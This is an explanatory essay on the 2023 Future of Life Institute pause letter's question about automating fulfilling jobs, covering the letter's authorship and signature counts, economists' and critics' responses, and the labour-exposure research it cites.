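# The 2023 Pause Letter's Question About Automating Fulfilling Jobs, and the Responses to It

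## The letter of March 2023, its authors and its signatories

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had been out for about two weeks when the press took up the letter. The Pause letter, as it is commonly known, is about 600 words long, most of them about the pause and about machines that people cannot understand or control. Its second paragraph also includes the question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" This "jobs question" is one of four consecutive questions that FLI left unanswered.

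### The text and its demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. A system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also listed measures for governments, including institutions to cope with the economic disruption the institute expected.

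The pause requested by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would not have applied to most AI research or to any system already on the market. FLI explained these limits in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which it published on 31 March and continued to revise. As a rough measure of what "more powerful than GPT-4" might mean, FLI suggested the amount of computation used in a training run, with the pause applying above some threshold.

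The four questions follow a claim that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". FLI first asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood, and then asked about automating fulfilling jobs. The third question concerns nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outwit and replace human beings, and the fourth is whether to risk losing control of civilization. FLI wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

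On its own, the jobs question is rhetorical and expects the answer no. The sentence about tech leaders that follows makes it at least as much a complaint about who decides. A few unelected executives might determine how much work remains for everyone else by choosing which models to train. A reader could accept that complaint and still think a world without jobs would be good, provided the public had chosen it.

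The proposed pause did not fully address the letter's question about automating jobs. FLI exempted systems already on the market, so even if the pause had gone exactly to plan, employers could still have replaced staff with GPT-4. At most, it would have delayed more capable successors that might plausibly automate "all the jobs".

### Who wrote it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its founding to 2014. Its co-founders include Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, and Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype (Fortune, 2023). FLI stated in its FAQ that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. It did not name the NGO heads, but it named two of the experts: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. By FLI's account,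 the other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign it.

Some people suspected that Elon Musk was behind the letter, because his name led many of the headlines and the Musk Foundation is a major donor to FLI. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting it and called the idea that Musk was trying to slow down competitors "hilarious".

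None of this establishes who wrote the jobs question. FLI credits its staff collectively. The headline of Albergotti's (2023) interview with Tegmark for the news site Semafor, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, comes closest to naming an individual, but in the article Albergotti wrote that Tegmark "helped lead the effort". Neither Albergotti nor the reporters who covered the letter in its first week attributed the question to anybody. Bengio and Russell were consulted and both signed, but FLI has not said what either contributed, so the evidence does not support quoting the question as the view of one or the other.

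The letter's wording was still changing shortly before publication. An early version asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". WIRED quoted that phrase in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), then updated the story to match the final text after OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper by two MIT students who surveyed early signatories, reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures and had their signatures weeks before it published the letter. Some of them may therefore have signed the version with the mistaken reference to GPT-5. It is unknown whether the jobs question also went through several versions.

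Six months later Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim had been to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because people who were anxious about it feared being called Luddites. That may explain why a letter with such definite demands opens with four questions, but it does not show how seriously FLI meant the second one.

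### How many people signed, and who did not

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) page for the letter showed 31,810 signatures in 2026. Struckman and Kupiec give a much larger figure, over 50,000 in less than two months. The two figures are hard to reconcile as counts of the same thing, because FLI's PDF copy of the letter, produced on 5 May 2023, a little over six weeks after the letter's date, has 27,565. If both of FLI's numbers are right, nearly nine in ten of the signatures on its page had arrived by then, and the total never came near 50,000.

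The most likely explanation, though this is a guess, is that the students' figure includes names that people submitted, while FLI's includes only names it had checked and published. FLI did at one point stop adding names to the public list while still collecting them. Gorrell reproduced the notice in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the newsletter Pirate Wires. It appeared above a list of about 1,100 names and gave high demand as the reason. Struckman and Kupiec do not give a source for their number. FLI's count is the better one to use for most purposes, though FLI was counting support for its own campaign.

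The early figures are even less reliable. On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures in total. The FAQ, dated the same day, counts over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, but FLI kept editing the page, so these counts may well come from a later day.

Some of the early signatures were fake. Before the press embargo lifted, the names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list, so Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the letter went public, Altman's name appeared again, as did that of the rapper Ja Rule. The list also included the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt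 with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which drew on reporting by the Guardian. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was also listed, but said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained that somebody had shared the embargoed letter on social media and that pranksters had added names before it was ready to publish widely. It said that it had since improved the process and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine. On another of its open letters, FLI says that it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of a vetting team review each name. It marks a signature as "verified" only after contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration. The prominent names on the Pause letter are therefore reasonably safe to rely on, but the lesser-known names are less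 certain, and the total is best treated as approximate.

### What a signature shows

Even a genuine signature is weak evidence of what the signatory thought about any one sentence in the letter. FLI acknowledged in the FAQ that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told WIRED that he had signed without agreeing with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked FLI to remove his name a day after he signed.

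The students' survey has blunter examples. Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails, mostly to the earliest signatories whose addresses they could find, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them that he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, whose attitude was probably more common, said that you weigh up a document like this and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

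The sample is small and leans towards people willing to talk to students about their doubts, so it cannot show what share of signatories had reservations. It does show that the 31,810 signatures cannot all be counted as votes against automating fulfilling jobs. Finding out what a signatory thought about that requires looking at what they said elsewhere.

### Signatories known for their views on work

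FLI published a selection of its most prominent signatories, several of whom had written or spoken about AI and jobs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had written years earlier of a coming "useless class", people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed. Vardi, despite his objections to the text, told the students that he was extremely concerned about AI moving into creative and white-collar work. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning also in the selection, has studied which occupations computers could take over. Andrew Yang and Daron Acemoglu spoke most fully about the letter and about jobs in the same interview.

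Yang had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of a universal basic income, largely as an answer to automation. In *‘You can’t trust A.I.’* (Vanham, 2023), a Fortune interview about a month after the letter came out, he said he wanted the six months for "meaningful conversations" about AI's effects. He expected GPT-4 to displace workers and thought its successor could make "a non-trivial amount of employment obsolete", giving the two million Americans in call centres as an example of people companies could replace. He did not blame the companies much. He said their business is to create value for shareholders, not to employ lots of people, so it is government's job to protect workers through a "very rocky period".

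Yang was worried about livelihoods. He talked about people losing jobs and needing help with the transition, and his example was a kind of work that few people would call fulfilling. He also largely assumed that firms would automate whatever they profitably could, and he hardly addressed FLI's question of whether they should.

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, did take up that question, though in different terms. Price (2023) interviewed him in April 2023 for *Daron Acemoglu*, published in the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Acemoglu said he had signed the letter because he thought companies were releasing large language models faster than anyone could understand or regulate them, and that this was "locking in a particular direction". He did not want to stop AI, or even language models.

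By "direction", Acemoglu meant employers' choice between using a technology to automate what workers already do and using it to create new tasks for people. His favourite contrast is between textile and electrical machinery. Textile machinery in Britain destroyed the weavers' high wages and pushed many of them into worse jobs in factories. Electrical machinery, a century or so later, made production more complicated, so factories needed people for maintenance, design, repair and engineering, and for a good deal of office work. Both raised output, but workers shared quickly in the gains only from electrical machinery. He thought that the AI industry of 2023 was heading the wrong way, towards automation, and that governments and researchers could still change its course.

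So he signed a letter that raised the prospect of automating "all the jobs", though he did not expect that to happen. He told Price that the United States would need a huge number of carpenters, electricians and plumbers over the next ten years, and he called their work "very meaningful". He also did not share the fear behind FLI's third and fourth questions, that artificial general intelligence would take over humanity, and he thought such arguments confused the debate. In Bocconi University's *The releasing of ChatGPT will be remembered*, another interview about his work on technology and prosperity, he complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from more urgent problems, the first of which he named as excessive automation.

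He has kept to this position. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI's capacity to extend human judgment and create new tasks matters as much as its capacity to automate, and that developers neglect the former, partly because of what they call a "pro-automation ideology". Their nine proposals include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Their summary of these measures does not include a pause in training.

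## What the question asks and what it assumes

FLI's president and one of the two experts it named as consultants on the 2023 letter had been wondering for years what people would live for if machines did their work. Before the letter, they mostly asked how people could live well after full automation, but in the letter FLI asked whether to automate that far at all.

### Work and meaning before 2023

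A *Digital Economy Open Letter* on FLI's website, written by a team of economists and dated June 2015, suggests policies to make AI's economic impact positive. Tegmark added the problem of purpose in *Life 3.0* (2017), his book on the long-term future of AI. Its blurb includes the question of how to grow prosperity through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose". In *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2017) introduced a podcast about the book by asking how people could find meaning if superintelligent machines "make all our contributions superfluous".

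In that podcast, recorded for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Tegmark separated income from meaning. If machines produced all goods and services, somebody would have to decide how to distribute the wealth. But people with enough to live on are not necessarily happy, so he also asked how a society could help its members flourish once it no longer needed them as producers. He thought everybody should discuss this because it affected everybody's future. The podcast already contained much of the 2023 question, including the demand for a public say. But Tegmark supposed that machines had taken over the work and asked what would follow, whereas FLI later asked whether jobs should be automated at all.

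Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) appears beside *Life 3.0* in the letter's notes. He also wrote about work in two articles for the World Economic Forum. Russell and Bouée (2020), in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, warned that even optimistic economists expected a future with a high standard of living in which few people had a useful role. They compared people in that future to passengers on a cruise ship, and thought many would lose meaning in their lives. They ran workshops with economists, AI experts and science-fiction writers to imagine a better future.

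*6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) summarised the ideas of more than 150 participants, including Acemoglu. They disagreed about whether the end of traditional work would be bad. Some thought people would use their freedom for exploration, volunteering or whatever else satisfied them, usually with the support of a universal basic income. Others called a basic income an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people have nothing of economic value to offer.

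The six scenarios reflect the views of both camps. In "Fulfilling jobs", machines take over unsafe and boring tasks while people move into more flexible work with more human contact. In another scenario, people have less need to work and find well-being mainly in meaningful unpaid activities. Russell and Susskind cautioned that none of the six was "unambiguously achievable or desirable". Still, sixteen months before the letter, one of the experts FLI consulted had put his name to a list of good futures, one of which had much less paid work.

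### The wording

By opening with "Should we", FLI assumed that people can choose or refuse automation. That is a large assumption, because thousands of employers each decide separately to hand some tasks to machines to save money, and each may be acting sensibly. A public that wanted to stop short of full automation would need some way to influence all those decisions. "Human-centric AI", one of the scenarios that Russell and Susskind described, includes incentives to develop technologies that increase the demand for workers, and taxes on automation where necessary. They also feared that a society with no agreed goal could be overwhelmed by "implacable economic forces".

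FLI addressed the laboratories that train the most capable models, which act earlier in the process than employers. There are far fewer of these laboratories than employers, which may be why FLI put a question about jobs in a letter to AI companies, though it has not said so.

"All the jobs" means full automation, but in the preceding clause FLI claims only that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". A job is a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may do well and others badly. Even if a machine could do them all, customers might prefer a person. The pro-work camp in Russell's workshops expected therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building to survive for this reason. However, the question assumes only that continued development could lead to full automation, not that GPT-4 could do everybody's job. Russell and Susskind cited a survey in which the median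 estimate among leading computer scientists was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at essentially every task within 45 years.

The phrase "including the fulfilling ones" most distinguishes the question from ordinary worries about unemployment. If income were the only loss, it would not matter whether the jobs were fulfilling, and a generous enough basic income would make up for it. FLI was pointing to a loss that money does not replace. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), published by the Brookings Institution two months before the letter, describes the same loss, because paid work gives some people a sense of purpose, a chance of self-fulfilment and a direction in life. It also warns that people define and use "meaning" inconsistently in this context.

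FLI did not define "fulfilling" either, and its wording may suggest that the dull jobs can go. Strictly, it does not commit FLI to that, because "including" picks out the worst part of a loss without approving of the rest. But a reader could easily take it that way, especially one who knew the "Fulfilling jobs" scenario, whose whole attraction is getting rid of boring tasks. It is also hard to decide which jobs are fulfilling. Acemoglu found carpentry and plumbing "very meaningful", but many people would not. A job with tedious tasks can also provide colleagues and a recognised place in the world, and its holder may miss those more than an outsider would expect.

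### Whether to automate, and who may decide

The question can be about whether full automation is good or about who has the right to choose it. Two imaginary cases show the difference. In one, a country votes in a fair referendum to automate every job and pay everyone a comfortable income. In the other, the heads of three AI companies privately agree to automate only dull work and leave the fulfilling jobs to people. Someone who objects to full automation itself should oppose the referendum result and be fairly content with the executives' agreement, while someone who objects to private control should have the opposite reaction.

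After the last of the four questions, FLI wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This objection applies to the executives, however kind their plan is, but not to the referendum, which so far favours the reading about control. The word "delegated" also fits that reading, since people can delegate only a decision that was already theirs.

But if FLI cared only about procedure, it had no reason to mention fulfilling jobs. The neighbouring questions are not neutral either, since FLI was not proposing that voters should be free to choose a flood of propaganda. Straight after the sentence about tech leaders, FLI wrote that developers should build powerful systems only when "we are confident that their effects will be positive". An elected government could fail that test as badly as a company. The referendum might therefore satisfy the demand for public control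 and still leave open whether anybody had good reason to expect the result to be positive.

The most plausible interpretation is therefore a presumption against full automation that only the public may set aside, and only for good reasons. This is a weaker position than "no", and it leaves open questions such as whether "we" means a national electorate or humanity, and what evidence could show that a world without jobs would be good for the people in it.

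Later explanations from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) do not fill these gaps. Its FAQ has no entry on the jobs question, but it does list "adverse impact on labor" among harms from AI systems "of any capacity", in reply to critics who thought FLI was ignoring present harms. That complaint differs from the letter's, since it covers a chatbot that lowers a translator's pay today as well as a future system that leaves no work for anybody. Tegmark discussed both the letter and jobs on the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, but as separate topics. The episode outline lists about 25 minutes on the letter and, some 40 minutes later, about nine minutes on "Job automation". His 2017 interview remains the clearest statement by anyone at FLI of why jobs might matter apart from income.

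### The labour study in the notes

FLI cited no source for the jobs question. The letter's first note lists twelve works in support of a broader claim, that extensive research shows AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". One of them, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), is a labour market study that estimated how much American work large language models could speed up. Three of its four authors were affiliated with OpenAI. The paper first appeared in the same month as the letter, and the figures below come from the August 2023 revision.

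The researchers used a database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Some tasks were exposed to ChatGPT alone, while others would need extra software built on the model, for instance to search a company's records. The researchers and a group of contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and GPT-4 rated them separately.

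They then gave each occupation three scores. E1 is the share of its tasks that ChatGPT alone could speed up, and E2 is the share it could speed up only with extra software. The low score is E1, the main score is E1 + 0.5 × E2, and the high score is E1 + E2. On the main score, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. ChatGPT alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks, and extra software raised this to between 47% and 56%.

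The 19% figure depends heavily on the weight of 0.5. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language model alone, and up to 49% had half or more exposed once the researchers gave full weight to tasks that needed extra software. The weighting also makes "half exposed" an odd description, because an occupation in which every task needed new software would score exactly 50%.

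A made-up example shows the difference between exposure and job loss. A grants officer at a charity has ten tasks, each taking four hours of a 40-hour week. A language model halves the time needed for five of them, such as summarising applications and drafting letters, but doesn't help with the other five, such as visiting applicants. The work then takes 30 hours instead of 40. Half the tasks are exposed, but only a quarter of the officer's time is freed, and the officer still has to do all ten tasks.

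If the charity has four grants officers, it could choose to keep them all and handle a third more applications, or to do the same work with three. In the second case somebody loses a job, but the occupation of grants officer still exists. Eloundou and colleagues found in their own checks that exposure often meant a model could do nearly the whole task. If the exposed tasks took no human time, the charity would need two officers instead of four. That would be serious for the two who lost their jobs, but the charity would still need grants officers. The real figures are less tidy, because the researchers did not weight tasks by the hours people spend on them. They also explicitly avoided distinguishing between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them, and noted that high exposure did not necessarily mean a machine could fully automate the tasks.

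So the study is poor evidence for "all the jobs", but it fits "including the fulfilling ones" rather better. By the human ratings, writers and authors scored 82.5% on the main measure, and interpreters and translators 82.4%. Poets, lyricists and creative writers had 68.8% of their tasks exposed to ChatGPT alone. The 34 occupations with no exposed tasks include dishwashers, meat packers and roofers' helpers. These results would have discouraged anyone hoping that machines would take the boring work first, as in the "Fulfilling jobs" scenario. But they match the phrase only loosely, because nobody asked the workers whether they found their jobs fulfilling. Stonemasons and athletes are also among the 34, while tax preparers were fully exposed on the high score.

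These estimates are from 2023. The raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. Systems in use in 2026 far exceed those limits, so the scores probably understate what AI can now speed up. Forecasts of AI's effect on employment still differ widely. For a session at its 2026 annual meeting, the World Economic Forum (2026) contrasted a projected 15% boost to labour output in advanced economies with a warning that 92 million jobs could vanish worldwide by 2030. *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), also from the Forum, sets out four scenarios for 2030.

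### What FLI proposed for jobs

Only one of the letter's proposals bears directly on employment. In the last of seven measures for AI governance, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for "well-resourced institutions" to cope with the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause". FLI did not describe these institutions, adding only that it was especially worried about disruption to democracy. The proposal also treats severe economic disruption as certain, which is hard to reconcile with FLI's earlier question about whether people should automate all the jobs. The two are compatible if some disruption is unavoidable and full automation is not, but FLI did not make that distinction.

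Governments would have needed such institutions with or without a pause, because existing systems would have stayed on the market. Eloundou and colleagues expected the economic effects of language models to persist and grow "even if we halt the development of new capabilities today", as businesses built software around the models they already had.

On 12 April 2023 FLI published a longer set of recommendations for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). In the introduction it warned that more sophisticated AI could "destabilize labor markets" and concentrate enormous power in a few "unelected corporations". Then came seven recommendations:

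- independent audits
- controls on computing power
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm
- measures against leaks of AI models
- funding for safety research
- standards for AI-generated content

None of the items on the Future of Life Institute's list is about employment. The list includes some form of six of the letter's seven measures, but omits the institutions for coping with economic disruption. FLI said the list was "by no means exhaustive". Its closest proposal to one about jobs was that the national agencies should require companies to assess how their systems affect people's rights and well-being and society at large. An agency could have read that as covering work, although FLI did not ask for this.

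## How critics and signatories responded in 2023

FLI said little more about jobs, but a handful of people challenged the letter's question about automating fulfilling ones. Most objected to what they thought FLI had assumed, either about how capable the machines were or about which kinds of work deserve saving. Hardly any of them answered the question with a yes or no.

### The charge of criti-hype

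The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published the most detailed reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, on AI Snake Oil on 29 March 2023. They agreed with FLI that the effect on labour was one of AI's main risks, along with misinformation and safety. But they thought FLI had chosen a speculative version of each risk and ignored one that was already hurting people. They quoted the jobs question under the heading "LLMs will obsolete all jobs" (LLMs are large language models, such as GPT-4).

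That heading turns FLI's question into a forecast, which FLI had not made. Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly disputing the claim just before the questions, that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". FLI cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 for that claim, and much of the excitement about GPT-4 came from its results on exams such as the American bar exam and medical licensing exam. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that tests designed for people are a poor measure of how useful a model is in the real world. They did not explain why, but the reason is presumably that a person who passes the bar exam can usually do other things a lawyer needs to do, such as questioning a client, while a model that passes may not be able to.

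They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that spreads exaggerated claims by a technology's makers about its power. If even OpenAI's critics say that its models might automate every job, OpenAI looks like the maker of something extraordinary. Coyne, who quoted all four questions in a blog post, similarly thought FLI's research agenda "elevates the allure of AI", at least commercially.

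Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI tools to shift power from workers to a few companies, a subtler effect than mass unemployment. For example, companies that built image generators had used artists' work without paying or crediting them, and the workers who filtered toxic content out of ChatGPT's inputs and outputs earned less than two dollars an hour. A pause in new development would do nothing about models already in use. They suggested taxing AI companies to increase arts funding, though they saw little political will for it.

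The critics were right about the pause, which exempted systems already on the market. They did not discuss FLI's proposal for institutions to deal with economic disruption, but it was too vague for an artist to count on.

Narayanan was blunter with the news site Motherboard, calling the jobs question and the two after it "nonsense" and "ridiculous". Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* reproduces these remarks, along with a tweet in which he said that long-term worries were valid but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He may have meant that the questions were ridiculous as a description of 2023, since he and Kapoor had already agreed that AI's impact on labour was a serious risk.

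### Bender and the Stochastic Parrots authors

In a Twitter thread that Reuters reported on, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also complained of hype. She was glad that FLI had asked about propaganda but called the questions that followed, including the one about jobs, "unhinged #AIhype".

Bender had also co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that FLI cited in the letter. On 31 March she and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a formal response, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported. It appeared on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after Google fired her. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames AI's harms on the people and corporations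 that deploy it, and asks regulators to prevent "exploitative labor practices".

In the full statement, which Techdirt quotes at length, the four wrote that FLI had addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed worker exploitation and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies first. This complaint about labour does not answer the jobs question, because it concerns how companies treat the people whose work they need, and FLI was asking about a time when companies might not need anybody.

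On the same day, the Future of Life Institute replied to such critics in its FAQ, saying that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It denied that the letter was hype, arguing that current systems could already compete with people at a very wide variety of tasks and that it knew of no natural law that would stop progress at that point. It admitted it might be wrong about this.

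FLI's reply is logically correct, since an illustrator can lose commissions this year and the whole profession can disappear later. But the critics were mainly complaining about which harms got attention. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen", and Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. Neither side measured where attention was going. Press coverage is slight evidence against the critics, because Reuters, PC Gamer and Techdirt all reported their account of present harms in stories prompted by the letter. It is harder to say whether lawmakers were equally interested in present and future harms.

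Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, also thought FLI had missed some important concerns. One was that AI might put large numbers of creative workers out of work, according to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. This criticism is odd, because the letter's phrase "the fulfilling ones" seems to include those workers' jobs. Perhaps she thought the question was too hypothetical to count.

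### Which jobs deserve saving

On 30 March, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis objected to the question in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He accepted that AI threatened jobs but called the question "too little too late", because automation had already put millions of people out of work, including factory workers, booksellers and travel agents. He found it insulting to suggest that the knowledge jobs now under threat were more meaningful than the ones those workers had lost, particularly when the suggestion came from privileged people who would once have dismissed such complaints as Luddism.

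The science writer Margaret Wertheim made a related point in May in *AI as Symptom and Dream*. She found the question patronising because it seemed to divide jobs into fulfilling ones that might be worth saving and others that people could hand over to machines. One of her examples was translation. A New York Times article had just listed translators among people who "handle rote tasks", but she had a friend who loved the work. She also remembered the translator Michael Heim explaining in "thrilling prose" why *Death in Venice* needed a new English version. She thought that paralegals, personal assistants and car workers could also find dignity in their jobs if employers treated them well and paid them fairly.

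Both critics assumed that FLI was willing to accept the automation of dull jobs, which its wording suggests but does not state. Still, Wertheim's example of translators shows how easily an outsider can misjudge which jobs are fulfilling.

Spinellis's charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because a late warning can still be a good one. The charge also doesn't fit some signatories well. Acemoglu had written about the weavers whom textile machinery impoverished, and Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that it was easy to ignore the part of the working class that automation had already left jobless.

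Wertheim came closer than most to answering the question. She wrote that perhaps "lots of jobs should be preserved, even the 'unfulfilling' ones", and suggested that dignity in work might be a human right. She rejected a world in which technologists decide who has a job and everybody else lives on a universal basic income. She thought this would be worse than feudalism, because peasants at least had work they could take some satisfaction in. She did not explain how a society would preserve jobs that employers no longer wanted to pay for.

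### Economists, and the missing yes

In a presentation titled *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2024), the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb went through the letter's four questions and answered the one about jobs with "Wrong question!" His journal article of the same title (2024) gives the reason in its abstract: economic models leave "no ambiguity on whether there will be jobs" but a good deal of ambiguity about how AI will affect inequality.

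One argument on his slides draws on the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow-growing productivity expand. In farming, the standard example, machines made food cheap, so people spent a smaller share of their income on it and more on other things, including services that machines could not make much cheaper. If AI does the same for office work, spending and jobs should move towards work that remains hard to automate.

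This argument holds only if something remains hard to automate. Full automation rules that out by definition, so Goldfarb was in effect denying that FLI's scenario would happen, and he did not say whether it would be good. He quoted a passage that separates the question of whether people could find fulfilling ways to spend their time if robots took their jobs from the question of whether society could distribute income fairly. FLI's wording points to the first question, but his next slides are about inequality, which belongs to the second.

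Joshua Gans, also an economist at Toronto, questioned the case for delay. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that nobody can tell whether AI will replace workers without trying it in real markets, so faster adoption would reveal the harms sooner. His argument works best for harms that people can reverse once they notice them. It is a weak objection to FLI's pause, because employers could have kept experimenting with GPT-4 throughout the six months.

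No well-known critic seems to have answered in 2023 that we should automate all the jobs. The closest answer was a reader's comment on a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The commenter, who worked for a consultancy that helps companies meet sustainability goals, found the focus on jobs "truly baffling" and would have been delighted if machines did all of the firm's work for free. But the commenter expected to find another job afterwards, and so was welcoming only ordinary automation. A company called Mechanize later gave an outright yes. According to Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, it argues that people can and should automate all jobs, and hopes that they will then flourish on welfare.

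Zvi Mowshowitz supported the letter but regretted that it mixed different worries. In *On the FLI Open Letter*, he argued that propaganda and lost jobs need very different remedies from losing control of the future. He was confident that FLI had combined them deliberately, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that could help prepare for either. He also noted that Max Tegmark, FLI's president, played down jobs when he endorsed the letter. If so, Tegmark did not treat the question about automating jobs as the main reason to sign.

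### Other critics, and the unions

Some well-known thinkers wrote articles about the letter without answering its question about automating fulfilling jobs. In *FrankenTech*, Skidelsky (2023) doubted that tech leaders could grasp the ethical implications of what they were making, and wondered whether those calling for a pause were sincere or only trying to gain an advantage. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, in *The post-human desert* (The Jordan Times, 2023), asked who would speak for humanity during the pause. He ended with the fear that human lives might become meaningless, which is close to FLI's concern, but he did not connect it with paid work.

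Unions often commented on AI in 2023, but none seems to have replied to the letter's question about automating fulfilling jobs. During that summer's joint strike by Hollywood writers and actors, the American union federation AFL-CIO published a poll on workers' views of AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says*, 70% of workers worried about AI replacing them and 59% believed a union could help, though a union federation has an interest in the second figure. In the autumn, before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, unions from several countries signed an open letter that UNI Global Union publicised. Kate Bell of the TUC, the British federation, said that working people had yet to get "a seat at the table".

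The unions' complaint resembles FLI's objection to "unelected tech leaders", but FLI wanted laboratories and governments to act, whereas the unions wanted workers to have a say. In *Stop farming out all the good stuff to AI*, the South African columnist Thompson Davy (2023) preferred the unions' position. She suggested listening less to "Big Men" and more to Hollywood's writers and to artists whose work companies had taken in order to train machines.

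### What early signatories said about jobs

The student survey by Struckman and Kupiec is again the best evidence of what signatories thought about work. Most interviewees were uneasy about job displacement, but they disagreed about how it would affect society. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, expected the biggest transformation of jobs in history, which would create new kinds of work as well as eliminate old ones. Rosman doubted that society could retrain people fast enough, and feared that a large unemployed population with no stake in society's success might turn violent.

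Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, came closest to FLI's wording. He was surprised by how much of the creative class's work AI could already do, and felt "vaguely threatened" because he writes and does mathematics. He thought AI was nowhere near human cognition, but said that in many jobs "it just needs to be good enough". This is also a fair reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, since an employer may replace a good illustrator with a mediocre machine that costs almost nothing.

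Alejandro Bernardin, a computational biologist in Chile who signed the letter, was partly drawn to the world without work that FLI was warning about. He thought it could be very good because people would have time to play, sing, dance and be with their families, which might be better for them than work. But he would have no job and did not know who would pay him, a problem that a basic income could in principle solve.

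These interviews show less about the jobs question than they seem to. The paper was not peer reviewed, although the interviewees approved what the students wrote about them. The students deliberately contacted extra signatories from MIT, and about three-quarters of the people they emailed contributed nothing. They also published two questionnaires, of 20 and 11 items, for people who had no time to talk. Neither has an item on jobs, though the longer one includes a question about what makes people nervous about AI. The students published no list of interview questions, so readers can't tell whether they or the interviewees brought up jobs. None of the published remarks about displacement directly answers FLI's question.

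### The capability objection in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan's distrust of exam results held up well for at least two years. In 2025 the Remote Labor Index tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on whole work projects. AI systems already scored high on many narrower tests, but the best agent could automate only 2.5% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

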